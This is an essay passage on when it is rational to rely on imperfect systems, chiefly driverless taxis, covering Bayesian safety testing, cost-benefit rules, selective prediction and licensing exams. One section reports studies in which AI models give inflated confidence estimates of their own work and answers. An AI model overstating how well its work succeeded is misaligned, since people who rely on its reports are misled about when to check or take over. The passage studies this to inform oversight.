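In conservative Bayesian inference, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes it, the assessor states only how confident she is that the failure rate is below some figure *g* and how low the rate could be. Infinitely many sets of beliefs fit these two statements. The method uses the set that leaves her with the least confidence after the test, so that assumptions she never made don't raise her confidence.

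For a test without failures, the least favourable beliefs are simple. Let *θ* be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most *g*, where *g* is below the limit *R*. The worst case puts the whole of *θ* at *g* and the rest just above *R*, because these are the good and bad programs that a clean record distinguishes least well. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the program meets the limit are

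*θ*/(1 − *θ*) × *e*^((*R* − *g*)*n*)

Suppose she is 90% confident that the program is at least a hundred times as safe as the limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Her odds start at 9 to 1, and she wants 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. The formula gives about 69 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) likewise reports that the method can require 69 million failure-free miles where Kalra and Paddock's requires 275 million.

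This saving comes from the confidence she started with. If she had been 75% confident, she would need 171 million miles, and at 50% she would need 273 million, almost as many as a tester who uses no prior beliefs. At 95% she would not need to test the program. So the method is only as good as the reasons for *θ*. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a manufacturer's past successes could provide such reasons. If all *n* of its earlier products met their targets, and we had no opinion beforehand, we should expect the next one to do so with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes would justify 90% confidence, provided that the new product is like the others. But a company is unlikely to have built eight driving programs a hundred times as safe as people, and it is hard to see what else could justify 90% confidence in its first.

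Starting out too optimistic also increases the amount of testing needed later. The 2020 study considered a test with 43 deaths, about as many as one would expect if a program 20% safer than human drivers drove 5 billion miles. Under the study's assumed prior beliefs, conservative Bayesian inference required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods, presumably because so many deaths are hard to reconcile with the belief that the program is a hundred times as safe as human drivers.

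### Which trips to test

All these calculations assume that the test trips are like the trips that passengers will take. Karp raised the same difficulty when he asked how anyone could know the population of problems, and it affected his own work. Cherniak noted that Karp and a colleague, Michael Luby, had felt obliged to end a mathematical analysis of some of their methods by reporting how one method had run on six examples. Cherniak warned that without a justified choice of cases, relying on a shortcut becomes a "so far, so good" gamble.

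An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a driving program makes a serious mistake on one in 10,000 ordinary trips, but on one in 100 trips with roadworks where a worker is directing traffic by hand. Suppose also that the regulator allows one in 1,000.

| Place | Trips with roadworks | Serious mistakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet suburb | 2% | 1 in about 3,400 trips | Pass |
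| City centre in summer | 15% | 1 in about 630 trips | Fail |

The same program passes wherever fewer than about 9% of trips go through roadworks and fails elsewhere, so it has no single failure rate that the regulator could look up. The success rates that researchers report for AI agents on tasks of a given length also depend on which tasks they choose.

But testers of a taxi can draw their cases from real use, which Karp could not do. If the cars take every passenger who asks for a ride in one district for a year, they will meet roadworks, dogs and wedding processions about as often as taxis there do. This weakens premise 2 considerably, because the tester doesn't have to specify which situations matter. She still has to decide what counts as a failure, which depends on what people want, though there is little disagreement about deaths and injuries.

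Her estimate holds only for conditions like those of the test. A driverless taxi's presence also changes those conditions. If pedestrians learn that it always stops for them, more of them may step out in front of it. If the taxi moves to another district, the assessor must also judge how much its old record still counts. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which adverse situations are less common in the new setting (9% instead of 14%), so the assessor is quite confident that the program will do no worse there. With no record from the old setting, she is 84.4% confident that the program meets its target after 200 scenarios without failure in the new one. A record of 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting raises her confidence to about 89.9%. A longer old record would add very little, because the remaining doubt is largely about whether the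 two settings are alike.

The trips must also be independent, and often they aren't. A hundred trips along the same road on the same sunny morning are not a hundred independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption of independence. In its driving example, consecutive failures require even more testing than the same number of failures spread out.

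### After an update

Software companies change their programs all the time, and strictly speaking a record applies only to the version that produced it. If we assume nothing about an update, we can't count any of the old version's miles towards the new one. If we are certain that the update made nothing worse, we can count them all. Realistic cases are in between, and a simplified version of the earlier example shows how much a little doubt about an update reduces the value of the old record.

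Suppose a program is either a hundred times as safe as the limit or slightly too dangerous to meet it. The assessor was 90% confident it was safe, and 69 million clean miles have raised her confidence to 95%. The company then installs an update that she thinks has a 10% chance of having made a safe program unsafe. Her confidence drops to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, and it takes another 108 million clean miles to return to 95%, more than the original test. If she puts that chance at only 1%, 17 million clean miles are enough.

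Even the lower figure is hard to reach if updates arrive every few weeks. Companies can reduce the doubt about a new version without driving, for example by running it on recorded trips and examining every situation in which it would have acted differently. This works best for a small change to ordinary code, since retraining a network can change its behaviour anywhere. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent methods that use driving from before a change to support claims about the program after it, but some of these rely on the assumption that the change was an improvement, which is what needs checking in a trained network.

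### Whether a good record is enough

Suppose a program has an excellent record, but nobody understands how it works. A philosophical theory called reliabilism suggests that this lack of understanding need not matter. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman argued that whether a belief is justified depends on whether the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. People recognise their friends' faces without being able to say how, and they are still justified in believing that a friend is at the door.

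Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this to computers in 2018, in *Grounds for Trust*. Their view, which they called computational reliabilism, is that scientists are justified in believing the results of a large simulation if it is a reliable process, even though they cannot follow all its steps. They listed four grounds for thinking a simulation reliable: verification and validation, checks that the results survive small changes in the assumptions, the history of successes and failures with similar simulations, and the knowledge of experts.

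Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in his 2019 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. He argued that careful evidence of accuracy is often a better guide than an explanation, because medical theories are so often incomplete or wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. The history of heart drugs also supports his argument. Doctors used to give heart attack patients certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which seemed to be a cause of sudden death. A large trial in the late 1980s found that patients who received the drugs were more likely to die.

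One objection to reliabilism is that a process can be reliable without anyone having reason to think so. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man with perfectly reliable clairvoyance who has no evidence that he possesses it. It seems irrational for him to rely on it, even though he is always right. Similarly, a passenger who gets into an untested driverless car is reckless, even if the car drives superbly. Durán and Formanek's list answers this objection, since it consists of evidence that people can collect. But this also means that people who accept the theory still have to test the program.

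To say how reliable a process is, one must first decide how broadly to describe it, which philosophers call the generality problem. What the program in the suburb is doing can be described as driving, driving in a suburb, or driving past roadworks in the rain, and it may be reliable at one of these but not another. Choosing which trips to test raises the same question. Cherniak had already remarked that a mind full of shortcuts is difficult for theories like Goldman's to handle, because a shortcut's reliability depends on the problems it is used to solve.

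I think understanding matters most when conditions change, and a program for predicting deaths from pneumonia is a good example. 

Researchers in the United States trained several models on hospital records, and one of them learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But if doctors had used the prediction to send people with asthma home, some would probably have died. The researchers noticed the problem because this model consisted of rules they could read.

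A defender of London can reply that the hospital should have tested the decision to send patients home as well as the prediction, and that a proper trial would have revealed the danger. That is true, but some patients in the trial would have come to harm, while reading the rule harmed no one. So a good record can justify relying on a program that nobody understands, as long as the program and the conditions stay much the same. If either changes, understanding the program gives people some idea of what will happen.

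### Learning from the first passengers

The obvious way to get the missing miles is to start small. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and regulations designed to change as results come in. Aviation already works somewhat like this. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand. A thousand flights cannot show that an aircraft type will be safe for its whole lifetime, but the authorities initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* reports that researchers have since developed a version for driverless cars, called "confidence bootstrapping".

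Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an idea of how fast a company could expand. If each stage of the expansion is a tenth as long as the failure-free record so far, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of a failure during that stage at one in eleven. The chance rises to one in two if each stage is as long as the record so far. A large fleet collects evidence quickly, since 10,000 taxis driving at Kalra and Paddock's pace would cover 275 million miles in less than seven weeks. But a company that starts with 10,000 taxis exposes many people to risk before it has any evidence of how safe the taxis are.

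The number of people harmed would depend on how dangerous the program is and how soon someone stops it. If it is as deadly as human drivers, it will kill three people on average over the 272 million miles of the failure-free test, as human drivers would. If it is ten times as deadly, the first death will come after about 9 million miles on average, whereas human drivers would cause a tenth of a death over that distance. Stopping for good at the first death would limit the harm, but it would also reject most good programs, because even a program as safe as human drivers will kill someone about every 91 million miles.

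Companies can reduce the danger of testing a self-driving car by putting a trained driver behind the wheel to take over when something goes wrong. The safety record then reflects both the program and the driver, so analysts have to work out what would have happened if she had not intervened. Eventually the car has to drive without her, and its first passengers and the people around it take a risk that benefits later passengers. The first passengers can choose an ordinary taxi instead, but pedestrians who live in the trial district can't opt out, even if they never ride in a taxi.

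## The cost-benefit rule for relying on a system that fails

Under Premise 3, a passenger may rely on a buggy taxi program if she knows that its bad cases are rare, or if someone can recognise and contain them. What counts as rare depends on how much would be lost in a failure. One failure in a thousand would be excellent for a program that recommends films but appalling for one that lands aircraft.

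The sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), treated reliance on other people as a bet with a possible gain and a possible loss. He had already given the cost-benefit rule for such bets in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981/82). One of his examples there is a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros late on a Friday. The shipowner needed £200,000 within half an hour because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his repaired ship until it was paid. The manager arranged the money in a few minutes, with no contract. The bank could expect more business from the shipowner if he repaid the money, but would lose £200,000 if he didn't.

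Let *P* be the chance that the other party performs as hoped, *G* the gain if he does and *L* the loss if he doesn't. Someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk should rely on him when

*P* × *G* > (1 − *P*) × *L*

Coleman called this placing trust, but the calculation is the same whether or not anyone can hold the other party answerable, so it also covers reliance on a machine. If *p* is the chance of failure, the two sides are equal when (1 − *p*)*G* = *pL*. The break-even failure probability is therefore

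*p*\* = *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If the manager valued the shipowner's future business at £10,000, he would break even at one default in 21. Someone who wants a program to suggest names for a kitten can tolerate a much higher failure rate. If a good name is worth $2 to her and reading a bad one wastes 10 cents' worth of her time, she breaks even when the program fails about 95% of the time. So premise 3 is too strict where little is at stake. It becomes more plausible if "rare" means "rarer than the break-even failure probability".

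### A five-mile taxi ride

To apply the rule to a taxi, we need a price for the risk of death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the worth of any particular person. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

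The passenger's gain is what the ride is worth to her beyond the fare. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, studied UberX in four American cities and found a gain of about $1.60 for each dollar riders spent. *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, which used data on Uber and Lyft in New York, estimates the gain at 72 cents. By these estimates, a passenger who pays $20 for a five-mile ride gains between $14.40 and $32.

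With the 2025 death rate from NHTSA, 1.10 per 100 million miles, the ride looks like this:

| Quantity | Five-mile ride |
|---|---|
| Chance of a death | 1 in 18 million |
| Expected loss | $0.78 |
| Gain | $14.40 to $32 |
| Break-even chance of a death | 1 in 990,000 to 1 in 440,000 |

An ordinary human driver easily passes the cost-benefit test. The death rate includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, so the passenger's own risk is lower. The calculation leaves out injuries, but even if counting them tripled the expected loss, the loss would be only $2.34.

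A much worse driver would also satisfy Coleman's rule. Even with the lower estimate of the gain, the passenger breaks even at about 20 deaths per 100 million miles, 18 times the actual rate. A program ten times as deadly as human drivers would therefore pass, but it would not deserve as much reliance as a human driver. The rule compares taking a ride with not taking one, so it doesn't answer Cherniak's question, which requires comparing a ride driven by the program with one driven by a human.

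If the two rides cost the same and are equally convenient, the passenger should choose the program only if it is at least as safe. If the program is $2 cheaper, she can accept an extra risk of death of 2/14,200,000, or about one in seven million, under the rule. Over a five-mile ride, that equals 2.8 more deaths per 100 million miles, so she could reasonably choose a program about three and a half times as deadly as the human driver. She would be choosing it for the discount, which doesn't show that she relies on it as much as on the human driver.

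### What it is worth to notice a failure

People can also make reliance worthwhile by limiting the damage from failures. In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer's hay baler broke when rain was on the way, and a farmer he had never met came and baled his hay for the price of the fuel, presumably expecting help in return one day. The second farmer risked damage to his equipment but kept that risk small by operating it himself.

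Cherniak's quarantine of calculator bugs works in a similar way. Suppose that a program fails with probability *q*, and that someone or something notices a share *d* of the failures in time to hand the task to a person. The hand-over costs *c*, and a failure that nobody notices costs *L*. The alarm also goes off in a share *f* of the cases that the program would have handled correctly. The expected loss per use is then

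*q*[(1 − *d*)*L* + *dc*] + (1 − *q*)*fc*

Take a program that fails once in 100 uses (*q* = 0.01), with *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 5. If the alarm catches 99% of the failures (*d* = 0.99) and goes off needlessly in 5% of the other cases (*f* = 0.05), the expected loss is about 0.40. A program that fails a tenth as often but never notices has an expected loss of 0.001 × 1,000, or 1.0. The program that fails ten times as often is therefore the better one to rely on, provided that its alarm is good enough:

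| Share of failures caught | Expected loss per use |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 1.29 |
| 50% | 5.27 |

It loses its advantage if the alarm catches fewer than about 93% of failures. At 99%, false alarms account for more than half of the expected loss, and they matter more when the stakes are lower. If *L* were 20 instead of 1,000, the user would do better to switch the alarm off. The software remedy for the Pentium chip is close to ideal because it misses no dangerous division and each false alarm uses only a little computing time.

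The formula assumes that the person who takes over never makes mistakes. In the example, she takes over in about 6% of uses. If she gets 1% of those wrong, with a loss of 1,000 each time, the expected loss rises from 0.40 to 0.99, which nearly eliminates the advantage over the program without an alarm. A driver who suddenly has to take the wheel after reading a newspaper may well make mistakes more than 1% of the time.

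### When a program should decline to answer

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition program, such as one that reads postcodes on envelopes, should pass a case to a person. This is the "reject option", which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the classical foundation for work on programs that decline to answer. If the chance of a mistake in a particular case is *r* and a mistake costs *L*, going ahead has an expected cost of *rL*. Handing over costs *c*, so the program should hand over when *r* is greater than *c*/*L*. With the costs from the example, that threshold is 0.5%.

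Applying this rule requires knowing the chance of a mistake in each case, not just the average. Suppose again that a program makes a mistake once in 100 uses. If all its mistakes fall in a tenth of cases that it can recognise, it can hand those over and handle the rest perfectly, at an average cost of 0.5 per use. But if every case has the same 1% chance of a mistake, every case is above the threshold, so the program should hand them all over, at a cost of 5 each, and is no use.

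Researchers now study this as selective prediction. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the measures that matter are the error rate among the cases a system accepts and its coverage, the share of cases it accepts. If a program answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 12 of those answers wrong, its coverage is 60% and its error rate is 2%. Users can set the threshold for accepting an answer according to the stakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to do this using questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, the method calculates an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers, then picks the most permissive threshold whose limit is low enough.

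Such a guarantee takes a lot of data when mistakes are serious. By the rule of three, someone who wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of the accepted answers are wrong must check about 600 accepted answers and find no mistakes. The later questions must also resemble the test questions, so the difficulty of choosing representative cases applies here too.

### How well AI systems recognise their own errors

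Isolating an AI system's failures requires some warning of them, and the easiest warning to obtain would be the system's own report of how confident it is. These reports are often far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three AI models 100 programming tasks, then had a second copy of each model inspect the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model choose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then let it try. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models' stated confidence in their answers to questions with how often they were right.

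| Study | Model | Average stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | GPT-5.6 Sol, answers rated 90% or higher | 98.5% | 83% |

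The model's judgement is probably better in general than the result for the conjectures suggests. The model picked the problems it was confident about, so the list would contain many whose difficulty it had underestimated. But *Blind Spots* (2026) also found that models overestimated their chances on tasks they had not chosen, by 13 to 15 percentage points for the best model and 38 to 41 for the worst.

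Users can set aside an overconfident model's unreliable answers if it reports lower confidence when it is wrong than when it is right. If its confidence is always 40 points too high, they can subtract 40. But a model's confidence can be accurate on average without being lower for wrong answers. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, Claude Opus 4.8 produced an acceptable proof about 2% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by about two percentage points. *TCSAlgBench* notes that a model can achieve this by reporting confidence close to 2% for every proof, which would not help anyone find the good ones.

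A common measure of this ability is the chance that a randomly chosen success is rated higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1. The reviewers in the programming study scored only 0.51 to 0.58 after seeing the finished work. They did slightly better before anyone had attempted the task, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution is reassuring, though the differences were small enough to be chance. When asked for estimates during the work, two of the three models usually became less confident as it progressed, but by about the same amount whether it was going to succeed or fail.

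GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored 0.71 on the conjectures. It settled 4 of the 17 that it had rated 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70, so its ratings would help a mathematician decide which problem to give it next. They would not be much use for warning of failure, since most of the highly rated attempts failed too.

Kaddour and colleagues got better results when they told the reviewer to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct. The share of faulty work rated 70% or higher was 72% after an ordinary review and 45% after a bug hunt. So a user who sent everything rated below 70% to a human programmer would have caught 28% of the faulty work with the ordinary review and 55% with the bug hunt. Even 55% is far below the 93% that the program with an alarm needed in the example above. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug hunt lowered the estimates for good and bad work almost equally, so correcting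 the original estimates would have worked just as well.

Users could instead ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested this with ten answers to each of 48 difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave mostly the same answer on 88% of the questions, but about 36% of those answers were wrong. The sample is small, but it shows that a model can be consistently wrong.

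People also misjudge themselves. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared models with one human tester on 200 questions, using a score that combines accuracy with how well confidence matches it. Claude Opus 4.6 and the human scored almost the same. The model got more answers right, but the human's confidence matched accuracy more closely. One person is too small a sample to represent people in general, and a quiz is not much like driving, but the result is a reason not to assume that a human professional always knows when she is wrong.

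### When checking is cheap

An alarm can also come from outside the AI system, for example when a user checks its output. Suppose that a task takes her *w* minutes to do herself and *v* minutes to check, and that checking reveals every mistake. If the program fails with probability *q*, she spends *v* minutes checking and then does the task herself in a share *q* of cases. Using the program saves her time on average if

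*v* < (1 − *q*)*w*

For example, GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of the programming tasks. If such a task would take a programmer an hour, the program saves her time only if she can check its work in less than 21 minutes. If checking takes 40 minutes, the program must succeed more than two thirds of the time to save her time.

When a computer checks formal proofs, *v* is close to zero, so it is worth using even a program that fails 99 times in 100. People may still need to do some checking. Khaitan and colleagues discarded two answers that were correct only because the problems, as written, left out a condition.

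Checks that miss some mistakes can also be worth paying for. In the programming study, an ordinary review cost 23 cents per task and a bug hunt cost 52 cents. About 72% of the solutions were faulty. At the 70% threshold, the bug hunt caught an extra 27% of the faulty solutions, or roughly one more for every five tasks. Ignoring false alarms, the extra 29 cents is therefore worth paying if catching a faulty solution saves more than about $1.50.

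The taxi passenger is worse off than the programmer, because she can't inspect a turn of the steering wheel before the car makes it. She can check the planned route on a screen and press a button if the car drives strangely, but much of what matters happens too fast for her to react. It can therefore be reasonable to rely on a program that drafts letters but not on one that drives, even if both fail equally often.

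### When nobody knows the probability

Coleman remarked that the chance of success is often the least well known of the three quantities. The manager at Hambros called it the one unknown in his equation. People can look for more information about it, and the rule shows how much that information is worth. Suppose that a user would gain 10 if a program works and lose 1,000 if it fails. She thinks it equally likely that the program fails once in 1,000 uses or once in 20. On average she would lose almost 16 per use, so she should not rely on it yet. If she could find out which kind of program it is, she could use the good one and avoid the bad one, for an average gain of about 4.5. The information is therefore worth up to 4.5 to her for a single use, and more if she wants to use the program often.

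The information may come from someone who profits from her decision. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing use stories to change what people think they will gain and lose, for instance by presenting the cost of recruiting friends and family as a benefit. A recruit can then follow the rule correctly and still make a bad decision. The same could happen to a passenger who knows about a driverless car only from its maker's advertisements.

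If she can't settle on a single probability, she can use a range, which philosophers and statisticians call an imprecise probability. She should rely on the program if the whole range is below the break-even point, and shouldn't if the whole range is above it. She doesn't need a more precise estimate in either case, which weakens premise 2. For the taxi ride, the break-even point is about 20 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, just under 15 million miles without a death would make her 95% confident that the program's death rate is below that point, compared with the 272 million miles it takes to show that a program is no deadlier than human drivers. So a rough estimate can justify getting in long before anyone can say that the program deserves as much reliance as a person.

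The choice is difficult when the break-even point is inside the range. A cautious person might act as if the highest failure probability in the range were the true one. This is sensible if the range is based on evidence, but someone who knows nothing about a program would have to allow for every probability from 0 to 1, and so would never use anything new. An even stricter rule is to ignore probabilities and compare only the worst possible outcomes. This does not help with the taxi, because the worst outcome is death whether the passenger rides with a program, rides with a person or walks.

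A milder kind of caution is very common. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls each, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with an unknown mixture of red and black. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, since they would have to think that red and black are both less than 50% likely in the second urn. A passenger might similarly prefer a human driver with a rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles to a program whose rate is between 0.2 and 2.0.

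Defenders of expected value reply that if her best estimate for the program is also 1.1, she is just as likely to die in either car. Her defenders can answer that she has no best estimate and that taking the middle of the range makes one up. This dispute is unresolved, but it matters only for comparing the two drivers. Even a failure rate of 2.0 is far below the break-even point of 20, so she can reasonably get into either car. She also doesn't know the failure rate of the human driver who turns up, because 1.1 is an average over good and bad drivers.

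### When the loss is catastrophic

Cherniak pointed out that an incorrect program for the mind would only embarrass researchers, but a failure of missile-defence software could cause an unprecedented catastrophe. As the loss *L* grows, the break-even failure probability shrinks towards zero. If the loss is a billion times the gain, relying on the system is worthwhile only if it fails less than about once in a billion uses, and Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can establish such rates by testing. The rule still gives an answer in principle, but nobody knows the failure probability needed to apply it.

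The rule can be used to compare two options that both carry some chance of the same catastrophe only if the loss is finite. If the loss were infinite, both options would have an infinite expected loss, so a chance of failure wouldn't be enough to rule out reliance. People don't treat even their own deaths as an infinite loss, since they cross busy roads to buy coffee. But the figure of $14.2 million comes from small risks and may not hold for large ones. Russian roulette carries a one-in-six chance of death, and multiplying the figure by one sixth gives $2.4 million, an amount for which hardly anyone would play. So the calculation for the ride is sound only because the chance of death is tiny.

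Expected value also assumes that people care only about averages, and Coleman said explicitly that his rule is for people with no aversion to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes. On her theory, a person can start from the worst outcome and multiply the possible improvement by a function of its probability instead of the probability itself. If she uses the square, she should rely on a system when

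*P*²(*G* + *L*) > *L*

For small failure probabilities, this roughly halves the break-even point. For the taxi, it falls to about one death in two million rides, and an ordinary driver is still about nine times as safe as that. Someone who takes 500 five-mile rides a year for 50 years has about one chance in 730 of dying in a taxi, but counting many rides together does not change the answer either, because the gains add up along with the risks. Both corrections could matter for a system that only just passes Coleman's rule, and they are reasons to demand a wide margin where failure would be catastrophic.

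### People who did not choose the risk

So far the passenger has weighed her own gain against a loss that may fall on someone else. A pedestrian crossing the street gets nothing from her ride and has not agreed to the risk. The calculation includes him by counting every death on the road at its full value, but this is not enough to answer his complaint. If a program were ten times as deadly as human drivers, the expected loss on a five-mile ride would be $7.80, and the passenger would gain at least $14.40. The calculation would still favour the ride, even though the pedestrian would face ten times the risk and someone else would get the benefit.

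If the pedestrian had a right not to face any risk without his consent, however, nobody could drive. The taxi company could instead pay $7.80 per ride into a fund for victims, and the passenger could cover that cost and still be better off. Compensation works reasonably well for broken legs, but a dead pedestrian can't receive the money. In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher proposed another test, under which people who impose roughly equal risks on one another have no complaint about those risks, but someone who imposes a greater risk than she faces in return owes compensation for the harm. Drivers can accept this test more easily than pedestrians, who endanger hardly anyone.

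Pedestrians already live with the risk from human drivers, so a program that is no more dangerous to them leaves them no worse off. The comparison with a human driver therefore matters morally for pedestrians' risk in a way that it does not for a passenger's own. A passenger may choose a more dangerous car to save $2 if only she will suffer for it, but it is much harder to justify making that choice for a stranger. The comparison must also treat people inside and outside the car separately. A program that halved deaths among passengers and doubled them among cyclists might cause as many deaths in total as human drivers do, but the cyclists would still have good reason to object.

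## What justifies relying on a human professional

Premise 5 is that it is rational to rely on a human driver. Nobody has verified the driver either, so a lack of verification alone cannot make it irrational to rely on a program.

This symmetry argument is sound, but it only shows that people should hold drivers and programs to the same standard. People may still have better evidence that drivers meet that standard, or better ways to make drivers meet it.

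### The same evidence for people and computers

Nine years before Cherniak's paper, the philosopher James Moor argued for judging computers and people by the same standard. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) argued that how well a computer makes a given kind of decision is an empirical matter, just as it is for a person. For most kinds, he thought, nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match people. He pointed out that we often conclude that other people are competent when all we know about their inner workings is what their performance reveals. Examining a program's code can help, since a program that performs well in general may have hidden bugs, but he thought that good enough performance would justify relying on a program without examining the code.

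Moor distinguished two sorts of evidence, the record of past decisions and the reasons given for them. If someone regularly picks winning horses, it hardly matters that she can't say how. But nobody can count how many of a professor's grades are correct, so people judge her by her reasons for giving them. MYCIN offered both sorts of evidence. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable, and it could list the rules behind its advice, so a doctor could check a recommendation without knowing the program's record. A modern chatbot's explanation is weaker evidence than MYCIN's list of rules because a chatbot, like a person, can produce a fluent justification that has little to do with how it arrived at the answer.

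Moor also imagined cars driven by computers. He thought that if they greatly reduced deaths, and accidents soared whenever people took over, there would be a persuasive case for not letting people take over. He wanted to permanently keep computers only from making decisions about our basic goals and values. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that it is impossible to keep these decisions from computers, because values are intertwined with the decisions that computers make. For example, a driving program that passes cyclists closely to save time already balances their safety against the passenger's convenience.

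Johnson's objection does not affect the symmetry, because a human driver also strikes such a balance. A more serious problem is that the same evidence may count for more when it comes from a person.

### What a licence shows about a person

To get a driving licence, a candidate typically passes a written exam and drives for an hour or less with an examiner. She may then drive alone almost anywhere. Gavran points out in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* that current AI systems would pass these exams easily, yet people still doubt that they are ready. His explanation is that we trust the human candidate both because she passed and because she is human.

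An hour-long road test at 25 miles an hour covers 25 miles. A program would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, the equivalent of 64,000 road tests, to show that it matches the human crash rate. A road test alone therefore provides almost no statistical evidence that a driver is safe. It is useful because examiners already know a great deal about people. Millions of earlier candidates passed similar tests, and most of them went on to drive tolerably well.

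Examiners also know how human abilities go together. A candidate who checks her mirrors, slows down before a blind bend and leaves room for a cyclist will almost certainly recognise a fallen tree, even if the test didn't include one. Suppose she handles all 20 situations in a test. If her success told the examiner about other situations only because the 20 were a random sample of them, the examiner could be 95% confident only that she fails in fewer than about one situation in seven, and nobody would license a driver on that basis.

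One study found that patients were slightly less likely to die in hospital if their doctors had higher licensing exam scores. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) linked the US medical licensing scores of 1,744 doctors to the records of 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania with conditions such as pneumonia, stroke and heart failure. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). Overall, 2.7% of the patients died in hospital, so this is a difference of about 25 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 27. The uncertainty is large, and the researchers worked within the organisation that looks after the exam data.

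*Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links weak results in two postgraduate exams to later disciplinary action. But *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum*, which criticizes how hospitals use licensing scores, cites a systematic review that found minimal correlation between those scores and other assessments of young doctors, including supervisors' ratings.

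The exam may still be useful despite these modest correlations, because the Pennsylvania study includes only licensed doctors and can't show how many patients would have died in the care of people who failed. But no hospital relies on an exam alone. Doctors also spend years treating patients under supervision, which is more like a program's trial period than like an exam.

### What the same exam shows about a program

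Henry Thompson, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, observed in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (1985) that the procedures for licensing doctors, judges and pilots hardly examine whether candidates have ordinary human sense, because examiners take it for granted. A program might therefore lack it and still pass.

Psychologists have an exact way to describe this problem. In a simple model, someone's score *X*ᵢ on question *i* is

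*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ

where *ξ* is the ability that the exam should measure, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the score depends on it, *α*ᵢ is a constant for the question and *ε*ᵢ is chance. Suppose that *ξ* is general watchfulness on the road and the question is whether the candidate can reverse into a parking space. Watchful people may well be better at this. But if a car has a separate parking program, its *λ*ᵢ could be zero, and perfect parking would then show nothing about how the car behaves at a junction.

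An exam can compare two groups fairly only if equally able members of both groups have the same chance of getting each score, which psychologists call measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody should interpret an AI system's score on a human test as a human trait without first establishing this. The paper compares doing so without that evidence to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of 0 that the robot had died.

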